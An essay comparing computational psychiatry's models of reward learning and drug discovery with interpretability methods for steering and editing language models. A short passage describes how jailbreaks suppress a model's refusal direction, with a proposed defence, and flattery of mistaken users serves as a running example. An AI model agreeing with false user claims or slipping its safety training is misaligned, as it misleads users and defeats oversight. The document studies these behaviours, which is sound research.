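# What computational psychiatry can teach about steering and editing AI models

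## The claim that understanding a mechanism gives better control

Computational psychiatry uses formal models of brain and mind to explain, predict and treat mental disorders. Its forerunners include the neural-network models of schizophrenia from the 1990s. By 2012 it had a name, a programme and a joint initiative of the Max Planck Society and University College London. It is based on the idea that the brain's function is to compute, much as the heart's is to pump. A doctor who knows that the heart is a pump can trace shortness of breath to a change in pressure, and Huys, Browning and colleagues (2020) argue in *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness* that disorders of the brain require the same kind of knowledge. It follows, they say, that a person could become ill because of what the brain has learned, even if nothing else is wrong with the neural tissue.

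Interpretability researchers in AI have a similar outlook. They try to work out how the numbers inside a neural network produce its behaviour, and many hope this knowledge will let them change that behaviour better than further training does. Schulz and Dayan (2020) have already linked the two fields in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, which proposed using psychiatry's computational ideas to study the flaws of artificial systems.

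Both hopes rest on the claim that people who understand how a behaviour comes about can control it better than people who don't. Psychiatry's most widely used drugs are a counterexample to this claim, or at least a reason to be cautious about it, and the founders of computational psychiatry began with them.

### What the founders hoped for

Antidepressants and antipsychotics help many patients, but nobody can explain in any detail why they work on the mind. Pharmacologists know which receptors the drugs block or activate, and psychiatrists can describe depression. *Computational psychiatry* (Montague, Dolan and colleagues, 2012) describes an explanatory gap between the receptor and the mood, and attributes it partly to the "(almost) unreasonable effectiveness" of the drugs. Because the drugs relieved symptoms without an explanation, researchers felt little pressure to find one.

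The drugs also leave many patients unwell, so researchers wanted something better. Montague and colleagues proposed starting with decision-making because so many disorders involve odd decisions, such as not exploring in depression, washing clean hands in obsessive-compulsive disorder, or taking a drug despite knowing the damage it does. If scientists could write equations for how healthy people decide, with a few adjustable quantities, they could measure those quantities in many people and see the different ways in which deciding goes wrong. The resulting categories would probably not match the existing diagnoses. The "ultimate hope" was a detailed model, running from molecules to behaviour, that would predict the effects of both malfunctions and manipulations. Treatment needs the predictions about manipulations, and Montague and colleagues thought a model accurate enough for that was a long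 way off.

One of the two approaches the field has since followed is theory-driven modelling, which states a mechanism in equations. One such model concerns working memory, where a group of neighbouring neurons stays active to hold a remembered location. Weakening a certain receptor on the inhibitory cells in the simulation makes the active group spread, which blurs the memory and makes it more vulnerable to nearby distractions. Huys and colleagues report in their review that experimenters looked for both effects in people with schizophrenia and found them, and that the two effects were correlated.

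A data-driven model uses patterns in data to predict an outcome, without including a mechanism. Researchers give an algorithm the questionnaires, brain scans and histories of patients whose outcome they already know, and the algorithm searches for a combination of these measurements that predicts it. With enough measurements per patient, some combination will fit those patients perfectly even if the measurements are pure noise, so researchers can only tell whether the model works by testing it on new patients.

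Theory might help with that by reducing several hundred button presses to two or three meaningful numbers, which gives an algorithm much less noise to fit. By the mid-2010s, one of the field's main practical hopes was that combining models of mechanism with such algorithms would better predict who responds to which treatment, and in time suggest new treatments. These benefits depend on the theory being roughly right.

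### Two patients who choose alike

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) describes how to measure a mechanism in one person by building a model of some process and then inferring that person's parameters from their behaviour. This can offer something a symptom checklist can't, as a small example shows.

Suppose a person can press one of two keys. Key A pays one point every time and key B pays nothing. The person keeps a running expectation V of what each key is worth and updates it after every press:

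V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward received, V is the reward the person expected, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error is added to the expectation. With α = 0.3 and V starting at 0, one rewarded press (r = 1) moves V to 0.3. The next error is only 0.7, so a second rewarded press moves V to 0.51, and further rewarded presses move it closer to 1.

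A point need not mean the same to everybody, so the rule needs a second quantity, the sensitivity to reward ρ. The person then learns from ρr instead of r:

V ← V + α(ρr − V)

Finally a choice rule turns expectations into behaviour. The usual one gives the probability of pressing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β sets how consistently the person picks the better key. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss; at high β the better key nearly always wins. Take β = 3 for everyone, and compare three people: a healthy one, a slow learner, and one to whom rewards mean little.

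| Rewarded presses of A so far | Healthy (α = 0.3, ρ = 1) | Slow learner (α = 0.05, ρ = 1) | Low sensitivity (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 73% |
| 10 | 95% | 77% | 76% |
| 20 | 95% | 87% | 77% |
| 50 | 95% | 94% | 77% |

The percentages are the chance of choosing A next. After ten rewarded presses, the slow learner and the insensitive person look almost equally impaired compared with the healthy person. A clinician who saw only these results would say both have the same deficit, a weak response to reward. After fifty presses, the slow learner has nearly caught up, while the insensitive person stopped improving long before. The learning rate changes how fast V reaches its ceiling, and the sensitivity changes how high that ceiling is.

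So the two people need different help. More practice is enough for the slow learner but would barely help the other. They might also need different drugs. Brief bursts of activity in dopamine cells seem to signal the prediction error, so a drug that alters those bursts should act like a change in α. A low ρ arises before the error is computed, and *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) suggested testing drugs that act on the brain's opioid system to treat it. The researchers expected the two deficits to have "radically different" causes and treatments, but their study did not treat anybody.

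"Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning" reanalysed 392 sessions of an experiment with 313 people to find out what goes wrong in anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is a core symptom of depression. Participants judged whether a cartoon face had a long or a short mouth. The mouths differed by 1.5 millimetres and appeared for a tenth of a second. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other, so people who responded to reward drifted towards the better-paid answer when in doubt. People who reported more anhedonia had a lower sensitivity to reward, but their learning rate showed no such relation. By contrast, a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, mainly reduced the learning rate in healthy volunteers.

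This neat result is weaker than it looks. Huys and colleagues found no strong evidence that either parameter separated depressed people from healthy ones, compared with a model that had no group difference. The estimates of α and ρ were also negatively correlated (−0.41), at least partly because a change in one can make up for a change in the other when the model is fitted.

Sensitivity (ρ) has a worse problem with β. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) shows that choices alone cannot separate the two. A person with ρ = 0.4 and β = 3 has the same choice probabilities at every step as a person with ρ = 1 and β = 1.2, because only the product of ρ and β affects the outcome. (The paper refers to a ratio, but in the rule above it is a product.) No amount of data from this task would help. The first person gets little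 out of rewards, while the second values them fully but chooses erratically, so it would be odd to treat them alike. The learning rate does not have this problem.

The logic of the example is sound, but later studies have not settled which of the two deficits people with anhedonia have. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, from 2021, reports that among depressed participants, greater anhedonia was associated with a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes, nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. The association disappeared when the analysis included participants without depression. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, from 2026, states its finding in its title and describes the earlier literature as inconsistent.

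### What there is to change in a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. It involves two main sorts of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes the activations as it processes an input, so they differ for every input.

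Developers and users have several ways to alter what comes out:

- Prompting changes only the input. Someone writes "be blunt" at the top of the conversation.
- Fine-tuning is further training. Developers show the model examples of the answers they want, or reward good answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until such answers become more likely. When nobody refers to the network's internal workings in doing this, it is behavioural training.
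- Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers that researchers believe to stand for something such as flattery or refusal. Stop adding it and the model is as it was before.
- Model editing changes selected weights directly, so as to alter one fact or behaviour, for instance the name of a company's chief executive after the old one has left.

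Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning need no theory of what goes on inside. Steering and editing usually start from one.

The puzzle of the two patients also arises with language models. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees. The weights may not encode the right answer, or they may encode it but another process, which favours agreement with the user, overrides it. The output is the same either way. An edit that writes in "Canberra" would supply a missing fact but would not change a tendency to agree, which would reappear with the next mistaken user. A developer can often distinguish these mechanisms without looking inside the model, by asking for the capital in a fresh conversation, just as fifty presses distinguish the two patients.

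### Four premises

"Understanding gives better control" is too loose to test. Spelled out, the argument in both fields needs all of the following.

1. Researchers can measure the mechanism in the individual case, meaning this patient or this model.
2. What they measure is a cause of the behaviour, and the right place to act on it.
3. A tool exists that changes it and changes little else.
4. The result beats the best alternative that ignores mechanism.

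The trouble between ρ and β is a measurement problem, and there are more mundane ones. According to *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry*, published in 2023, recent tasks take 15 to 40 minutes each and are each designed to measure only a few parameters, so a fuller picture of one patient would need several tasks. Language models are much easier to observe, because a developer with access to the weights can record every activation exactly, as often as needed, though it is harder to work out what the activations represent.

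Even a perfectly measured variable may not be a cause of the problem. Low sensitivity to reward, for example, could result from months of depression, in which case raising it might not relieve the depression. Likewise, a direction in a network that reliably accompanies flattery may be a by-product of whatever produces the flattery.

The true cause of a problem may not be the best place to intervene. Huys and colleagues describe a simulation of depression in which the fault is poor clearance of glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons. An emotional region becomes overactive and suppresses a region needed for deliberate thinking. In the simulation, a serotonin drug fixes this by quieting the overactive cells, but it doesn't correct the glutamate problem. Understanding the mechanism is useful here because it shows that treatment can target something other than the original fault. Timing can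 also matter. Attending to one's breathing may help an anxious person who is calm, but make things worse during a panic attack.

Pramipexole shows how awkward the tools can be. Doctors use it in Parkinson's disease because it stimulates dopamine receptors. At the low dose in the 2013 data, however, it probably reduces dopamine bursts by acting on receptors that restrain the cells' own dopamine release. Someone who chose the drug by its label to strengthen a weak learning signal could weaken it further.

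Enthusiasts most easily forget the premise that an intervention must work better than the best alternative. An intervention can rest on a correct account of the mechanism, affect only what it targets, improve the outcome, and still be a poor choice because something simpler works better. In psychiatry, the alternatives are existing drugs, talking therapies, and algorithms that predict who will benefit without explaining why. In AI, they are careful prompting and fine-tuning. These are strong alternatives, and people have spent years improving them by trial and error.

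The premises can also fail separately, so a single result doesn't settle whether the theory is right. A treatment aimed at a mechanism may fail because the theory is wrong or because the tool is bad, and it may work even if the theory is wrong, as the history of psychiatric drugs shows.

### Early doubts, and a verdict from 2022

The psychiatrist Martin Paulus doubted early on that understanding mechanisms would lead to better treatment, and in 2015 he called for pragmatism instead of mechanism in biological psychiatry. Paulus works in computational psychiatry himself and co-wrote the 2020 review that compares the brain with the heart. His doubt is mostly about the last premise. A psychiatrist needs to know what will help a particular patient, and a good prediction of that is valuable even without an explanation.

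The founders were careful too, at least in places. In *Editorial*, which introduced a new journal for the field, Dayan and Montague (2017) wrote of the possibility of "revolutionary progress" and, close by, of a field taking its "first baby steps".

Five years later, Hitchcock, Fried and Frank (2022) judged in *Computational Psychiatry Needs Time and Context* that computational psychiatry had so far had little influence on clinical practice. They repeated a joke in the field that reviews promoting its promise had outpaced its results. But they did not take the disappointment as proof of a basic flaw, because they thought the early predictions had been too optimistic about a very hard subject.

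They thought the trouble was that researchers had treated very different problems as if they were the same kind of thing. Many early studies, including some of their own, compared people who shared a diagnosis with healthy people at one point in time and looked for the parameter that differed. This works if everyone with the diagnosis has the same underlying fault. General paresis of the insane, for example, turned out to be late-stage syphilis, which is caused by a bacterium, and for a while this discovery raised hopes that other mental disorders would prove equally simple.

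Research on Parkinson's disease comes fairly close to what Montague and colleagues had hoped for, because a theory of mechanism predicted what a manipulation would do, including its side effects. Dopamine cells die in the disease. Models of the affected circuit predicted that unmedicated patients would learn poorly from good outcomes and relatively well from bad ones, and that medication would reverse the pattern. Experiments confirmed this, and Hitchcock and colleagues count at least fifteen replications. The pattern may also explain why the medication makes some patients impulsive.

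Hitchcock and colleagues place major depression at the other end of the range, along with generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress and alcohol use disorder. Five hundred people diagnosed with depression may have developed it in very different ways, through processes that reinforce one another over months and depend on what is happening in their lives. If that's right, a single number from a half-hour task is unlikely to show how to help them, however well the equation describes learning. Hitchcock and colleagues recommend models that track people over time and account for their circumstances, which makes measuring the mechanism in one patient much harder than the two-key example suggests.

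## What makes an intervention mechanistic

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with the drug levodopa because of what researchers learned about dopamine. Around 1960, post-mortem studies found that patients' brains contained far too little of it. Dopamine can't pass from the blood into the brain, but levodopa can, and the brain converts it into dopamine. Nobody would have picked this compound to treat stiffness and slowness without knowing this. If the lack of dopamine had been a harmless by-product of the disease, levodopa should not have helped.

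Few psychiatric drugs have a history like this, although most now come with an explanation of some kind. The same goes for methods of changing language models. Two tests help to find out whether the explanation did any work:

- The choice test: would anyone have chosen this intervention without the claim about mechanism?
- The failure test: would the intervention fail if the claim were false?

An intervention is mechanistic if nobody would have chosen it without a particular claim about the mechanism and it would fail if that claim were false. Both conditions are necessary because an intervention can meet one without the other. A researcher may reason from a false theory to a drug that works for another reason. A drug discovered by accident must also work through some mechanism, but nobody used knowledge of that mechanism to find it.

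A successful intervention is stronger evidence for a theory if it would probably have failed were the theory false. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and an intervention based on it would work 90% of the time if the theory is true. If the intervention would work only 10% of the time when the theory is false, one success raises the theory's probability from 50% to 90%. If that figure is 80% instead, one success raises the probability to only 53%.

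### Causing, predicting and explaining afterwards

The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, defends an account on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. One of the entry's examples is a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms well, but pushing it down with a finger doesn't bring one. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

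P(storm | needle low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

where "do" means that someone set the needle from outside instead of just observing it.

Interpretability researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read variables, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a variable may be easy for a probe to read and still be "epiphenomenal", meaning it is present in the activations but has no effect on what the model does next.

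Changing something and seeing a result isn't quite enough either. If patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, and the ingredient in it does nothing, then swallowing the ingredient still goes together with recovery. To rule this out, Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention I that is meant to show that X causes Y:

- I alone sets X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
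- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo does.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

In a language model, for example, X could be an internal tendency to side with the user and Y the amount of flattery in the answers. A change to the activations that made every answer curt would, like the placebo, reduce flattery whether or not it altered that tendency.

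Woodward's account is about causation, and a causal claim doesn't need to specify a mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery even if nobody knows how. (In the *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward grants that someone might argue for an account of such claims in terms of laws and mechanisms instead.) A mechanistic claim adds an intermediate step, M, so that the drug changes M and the change in M relieves the symptoms. Each link is a causal claim that needs its own evidence, and if the drug works only through M, the benefit should disappear when researchers stop M from changing.

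An intervention must do more than act on a physical part of the system to count as mechanistic. Every psychiatric drug binds to some molecule, and ordinary fine-tuning changes a network's weights. If acting on a physical part were enough, behavioural training would count as mechanistic too, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of intervention from another.

### Three drugs

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused the illness, and had been injecting guinea pigs with urine and then with uric acid. He used a lithium salt of uric acid because it dissolves well. The animals became placid, and Cade tried lithium on patients. His theory was wrong, and it gave no reason to try lithium. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, including the inhibition of an enzyme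 called GSK-3. If one of these turns out to be right, it will explain why lithium works and may suggest a better drug, but psychiatrists found and used lithium without knowing how it worked.

Ketamine is a less clear case. It had been used as an anaesthetic for about thirty years when a small placebo-controlled trial, published in 2000, found that a single dose relieved depression within three days. The investigators had some reason to think the brain chemical glutamate mattered in depression, and they knew ketamine blocks one of its receptors, the NMDA receptor. So a claim about mechanism, though a vague one, helped them choose the drug. The failure test is harder to pass. Memantine blocks the same receptor and has not proved to be a useful antidepressant. In a small trial from 2018, a drug that blocks opioid receptors removed most of ketamine's benefit, which the glutamate account gave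 no reason to expect. It is still unclear which of ketamine's actions relieves depression.

The use of xanomeline for schizophrenia also began with luck. Eli Lilly tested the drug against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s because it activates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the brain chemical acetylcholine. Patients in one trial took a placebo or 75, 150 or 225 mg a day. *Beyond dopamine*, a review of newer schizophrenia drugs, reports that hallucinations, agitation and suspiciousness decreased, more so at higher doses. Andrew Miller, who co-founded the company that later revived the drug, called this "an accidental, serendipitous discovery" in Fierce Pharma's *For Bristol Myers Squibb's newly approved schizophrenia drug*. But many patients had nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea, and Lilly stopped developing it.

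The rest of the story is about reasoning. Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors all over the body. Researchers believed that the receptors in the brain relieved psychosis, while those in the gut and the glands caused the side effects. If so, adding a drug that blocks muscarinic receptors but stays out of the brain should remove the side effects and keep the benefit. Trospium fits this description, and doctors already prescribed it for overactive bladder. (Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Karuna Pharmaceuticals, Miller's company, credited Miller, while Healio's *the inside story of cobenfy* (2024) credits Steven Paul, a former head of Lilly's research laboratories.)

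Nobody would add trospium, a bladder drug, to an antipsychotic without this reasoning. The combination could also have failed in two informative ways. If the side effects came from the antipsychotic's action in the brain, they would have persisted. If the benefit depended on receptors outside the brain, trospium would have eliminated it.

Breier, Brannan and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of trospium's ability to mitigate cholinergic adverse events related to xanomeline*, tested the first half of this in healthy volunteers. The analysis covered 68 people assigned to take xanomeline for a week, 35 with trospium and 33 with a placebo, though a few dropped out early. Nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, sweating or excess saliva affected 34.3% of the trospium group and 63.6% of the placebo group. Blood levels of xanomeline were about the same in both groups, so trospium did not work simply by keeping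 xanomeline out of the blood, which is one of the bypass routes that Woodward's conditions forbid.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The comparison of rates was post hoc. On the key planned measure, the volunteers' own ratings on a 100-millimetre scale, the groups differed by only 1.54 millimetres, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Breier and colleagues think the scale was too insensitive. The groups also differed in the two days before anyone took xanomeline, when 33.3% of the placebo group already had such symptoms, against 5.7% of the trospium group. Some of the later gap may therefore have nothing to do with blocking xanomeline.

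A later trial in patients gave more specific support. *Cross-diagnostic determinants of cognitive functioning* reports that constipation and dry mouth were among the most common side effects of the combination, whereas xanomeline alone causes diarrhoea and excess saliva. A strong blockade outside the brain would be expected to produce this reversal. The combination also remained effective against psychosis, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for schizophrenia in September 2024, as *Xanomeline-trospium* reports. The antipsychotic effect had been discovered by chance, and mechanistic reasoning then made the drug tolerable.

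### Steering with a difference of averages

The most common way to steer a language model takes four steps. To reduce flattery, for example, a researcher would

1. collect one set of texts in which the model flatters the user and another in which it doesn't;
2. run both through the model and record the activations x at one chosen layer;
3. average each set and subtract, which gives the steering vector v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average over the flattering texts and μ₋ the average over the others;
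4. add the vector whenever the model runs, so that x becomes x + αv.

The strength α is a number that the researcher picks. A positive α should produce more flattery, and a negative one less.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) on the flattering texts and (1, 2) on the unflattering ones, then v = (2, −1). With α = −0.5, adding αv changes an activation of (3, 1) to (2, 1.5), halfway to the unflattering average.

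In an early version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built the vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. Later methods average over many pairs, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes. The formulas above follow *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability.

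Someone with no idea how the model produces flattery could follow this recipe, given examples labelled "flattering" or "not flattering". The same examples would also work for fine-tuning. Researchers often choose even the layer by trial and error. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), they compute candidate vectors at many layers and positions in the text, and often keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect on behaviour.

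Steering assumes that the model represents a concept as a roughly straight direction in its activations, and Zhang and colleagues write that its effectiveness relies on this. But steering can apparently work where the assumption fails. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) successfully steered whether models call on outside tools, such as a search engine, although the activations for tool use had no consistent direction. The suggested explanation is that the models reasoned in steps with headings, and the choice to use a tool was concentrated in a single piece of text in the heading, so steering at that point may be enough.

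There is a further difficulty with saying that a successful vector is the model's direction for flattery. For a small change Δx in the activations, the change in the output is approximately JΔx, where J is a matrix of sensitivities. Take any u for which Ju = 0. Then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

so v and v + u steer equally well. In the two-number example, if the output depended only on the first number, (2, −1) and (2, 5) would have the same effect, even though they point in very different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind and then tests it on five traits and two families of models. Vectors with an added component at right angles to the original changed behaviour indistinguishably from the original.

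Success with a difference of averages is weak evidence that anyone has understood the behaviour. Controls can strengthen it somewhat. The tool-use study also tested random vectors of the same length and vectors built from shuffled labels. If those worked just as well, the labels would have contributed nothing. But a vector that works better than these controls shows only that the labelled examples contained useful information, which fine-tuning also depends on.

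### Setting one feature of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary of features. It has an encoder, which takes the activation x and computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ comes close to x while most entries of z are zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses a version in which σ sets every value below a threshold to zero.

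To steer, they clamp one feature f, which means that they replace its activity z_f with a fixed value α and leave the other features alone. The rebuilt activation is never a perfect copy, so they first calculate the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ and add it back at the end:

x′ = x̂(z with z_f = α) + e

If they left out e, the model would continue from a degraded copy of its own activations, and a change in its answers might come from the damage. Since the decoder only multiplies and adds, the whole procedure simplifies to

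x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

where d_f is the feature's row in W_dec. This is a steering vector again, but with a strength that depends on the text. If the feature stands at 2 and α is 10, the model receives 8 units of d_f; if the feature already stands at 10, nothing changes. Clamping is therefore closer to Woodward's idea of an intervention than ordinary steering is, because it fixes the feature's value whatever the earlier layers computed, whereas ordinary steering adds to whatever is there.

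Steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can also involve more understanding. An SAE learns its features without labels, so nobody built the feature to produce a particular behaviour. If researchers see a feature activate on texts about baseball and correctly predict that clamping it will make the model bring up baseball, their claim has passed a test it could have failed. Jørgensen and Hansen make much the same argument for checking feature labels by steering.

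In practice, the prediction often depends partly on labelled examples and on how well the feature steers. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, so their method still relied on labelled examples. They then kept only features with a high "output score", a proxy for how well a feature steers, and chose the best of 20 values of α for each feature. These steps make sense if the goal is good steering. But when researchers pick a feature partly for its effect on the output, they can't treat that effect as full confirmation of their interpretation of the feature.

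### Two ways to change a matrix

Unlike steering, a rank-one edit changes some of the model's weights. The best-known version, a 2022 method called ROME, is based on the assumption that certain weight matrices in the middle of a language model work like lookup tables. An input pattern k, called the key, represents a subject such as Australia. Multiplying k by the matrix W gives an output pattern Wk, which carries facts about the subject to later layers.

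To make a model answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, an editor would choose a layer and record the key k that the model computes for Australia. The next step is to find an output pattern v\* that leads the model to say "Canberra". The editor then changes the matrix so that k produces v\*:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k confirms that W′k = v\*. For any other key q, the output changes by (kᵀq / kᵀk)(v\* − Wk). The output for a key at right angles to k stays the same, while the output for a key that overlaps with k by half receives half the change. ROME uses a refined version of this formula that changes the outputs for keys common in text as little as possible. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

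This method depends on a theory more than the others do. Without the idea of a lookup table, nobody would think of solving for a matrix that turns k into v\*. The method does less well on the failure test, because the editor finds v\* by optimising the model's output until it is "Canberra". That step is a small amount of behavioural training, and it might succeed even in a layer that doesn't normally store the fact.

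Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that uses hardly any theory. Instead of adjusting every number in a weight matrix, developers freeze W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows high, there are 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many. Training on examples then adjusts B and A, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and developers don't need a view about what W does. By using thin matrices, developers are guessing that a small change will be enough, but they aren't making any claim about where flattery or any fact resides.

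If B has one column and A has one row, then BA is a rank-one matrix, the kind that ROME adds. The two procedures could therefore in principle produce the same matrix. ROME would calculate it from a claim about lookup tables, while the other procedure would learn it from examples, so someone who had only the edited weights could not tell whether the edit was mechanistic.

Between these two lies a method in which researchers first identify the weights they think responsible and then train only those. Zhang and colleagues write it as

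θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

where θ is all the weights, Δθ is the change that training proposes, and M is a mask that lets the change through in some places and blocks it in others. Only the mask depends on a claim about mechanism, which makes the claim easy to isolate. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the mask misses the real cause, the training may fall short, move the behaviour elsewhere or cause side effects. An obvious check is to train a random selection of weights of the same size. If that works as well, finding the responsible weights has added nothing.

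### A handle or a mechanism

Many interpretability researchers would find the two tests too strict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a large survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic if it deals with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on those internals, for example by steering. By this definition, a probe that only reads a variable isn't mechanistic until researchers use the direction it found to change the model's behaviour.

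There is a good case that finding a direction that steers a model gives us mechanistic knowledge, even if the method is simple. Nobody knows in advance whether adding a single direction at one layer will be enough to make a model refuse requests. Refusal could have depended on thousands of unrelated details, so that no single change had a coherent effect. Someone who finds a direction that works has therefore learned something about the inside of the network that its ordinary outputs would not have revealed. This is somewhat similar to how Cade learned something about mania by treating it with lithium.

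Barez and colleagues write that showing an intervention can change a behaviour is a "much weaker claim" than showing precisely what produces it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a successful steering vector a "control handle". Its success shows that P(y | do(x := x + αv)), the distribution of the model's outputs y when someone adds the vector v at strength α, varies with α. It doesn't show that the model itself uses v to compute anything, since v may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model never uses on its own. Joshi and colleagues also rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

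Part of the disagreement is over the word "mechanistic", which has never had a single meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a narrow technical sense, which requires research to discover causal mechanisms that explain at least part of the path from input to output, and a narrower one, which requires the complete path. A steering vector explains at most the path from one layer to the output, and doesn't show what in the prompt led the model to flatter. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be falsifiable, which is close to the failure test.

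To judge whether understanding gives better control, we need to know which came first. With a difference of averages, researchers get control from labelled examples and may then learn something from it. This is a legitimate way to do science, and lithium shows that it can produce good treatments, but it doesn't support the claim that understanding led to the control. According to Joshi and colleagues, the case would be stronger if the vector kept working on new kinds of text, had specific effects, and combined with other interventions as a theory of the model's computation implies.

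Knowledge that began as a handle can lead to a mechanistic intervention. Zhang and colleagues describe research showing that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, suppress the refusal direction but leave intact the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. A developer who knew this could add the refusal direction back only when the harm signal is high and the refusal signal is low. The developer would not think of this rule without the finding, and the rule should fail against jailbreaks that disguise the harm well enough to keep the harm signal low. It would therefore pass both tests, even if the vector it added were an ordinary difference of averages.

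## Measuring a mechanism in one patient or one model

A developer who wants a model to refuse only harmful requests needs an accurate measure of harm for each request, just as a psychiatrist who wants to treat a low learning rate needs an accurate estimate for each patient. Differences between groups don't provide this, because a parameter can differ on average between depressed and healthy people and still be too noisy to use with any one person.

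Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, set out four things that computational psychiatrists often take for granted about parameters such as the learning rate:

- Parameter recovery: if researchers simulate a person with a known learning rate and fit the model to the simulated choices, they get roughly the same learning rate back.
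- Test–retest reliability: someone who repeats the task some weeks later gets a similar value.
- Generalization across tasks: people with a high learning rate in one task tend to have a high one in other tasks.
- Relation to symptoms: the parameter goes up or down with something patients complain of.

When a model includes both sensitivity to reward (ρ) and consistency of choice (β), neither parameter passes the recovery test, because only their product affects the choices. A parameter that passes can still fail any of the other three tests.

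### Five tasks and 548 people

Pike and colleagues recruited 548 people online from the general UK population and gave them five tasks and seven questionnaires on topics such as depression, anxiety, apathy and fatigue. In one task, people chose among four doors whose chances of winning and losing drifted over 200 choices. In another, they could earn points by sorting digits into odd and even, or decline if the effort didn't seem worth it. Two more involved slot machines and gambles. The fifth was adapted from a 2013 experiment that linked anhedonia to low sensitivity to reward, with moving dots replacing the original cartoon mouths. For each task, the researchers compared five models and kept the best. Two weeks later, 115 of the participants did the tasks again.

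Recovery was mostly excellent, with correlations above 0.75 between the values used in the simulation and those estimated from the simulated data. The lowest correlation was 0.46, for reward sensitivity in the dots task. This is a lenient test, though, because simulated people follow the model exactly and real people may not.

Retest reliability depended on how the researchers fitted the data. It averaged 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they fitted the two sessions separately, and about 0.64 when they fitted both in one model that allows for the uncertainty in each person's values. The paper's summary, "good-to-excellent", describes the second figure better than the first. In the dots task, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero by either method.

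A doctor who has tested a patient once, and has a single estimate to go on, is closer to the first figure. If true values follow a bell curve, the uncertainty about one person's true value has a standard deviation of

√(1 − reliability)

measured in units of the spread between people. At a reliability of 0.43 this comes to about 0.75. A patient with an exactly average score could then have a true learning rate anywhere from about the 7th percentile to the 93rd, with 95% confidence. Even a reliability of 0.9 would leave a range from the 27th to the 73rd.

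Parameters with similar names were generally unrelated across tasks. Learning rates appeared in the winning models of only two tasks, and they did not correlate. This is weak evidence against a general learning rate, because one of the two came from the unreliable dots task, where participants knew from the start which side paid better and had little to learn. Parameters that work like β correlated somewhat more strongly. The strongest correlation between two tasks was 0.23, or about 0.35 when Pike and colleagues estimated it within a single model. Grouping the parameters by task described the retest data better than grouping them by what they supposedly measure, although neither grouping fitted well.

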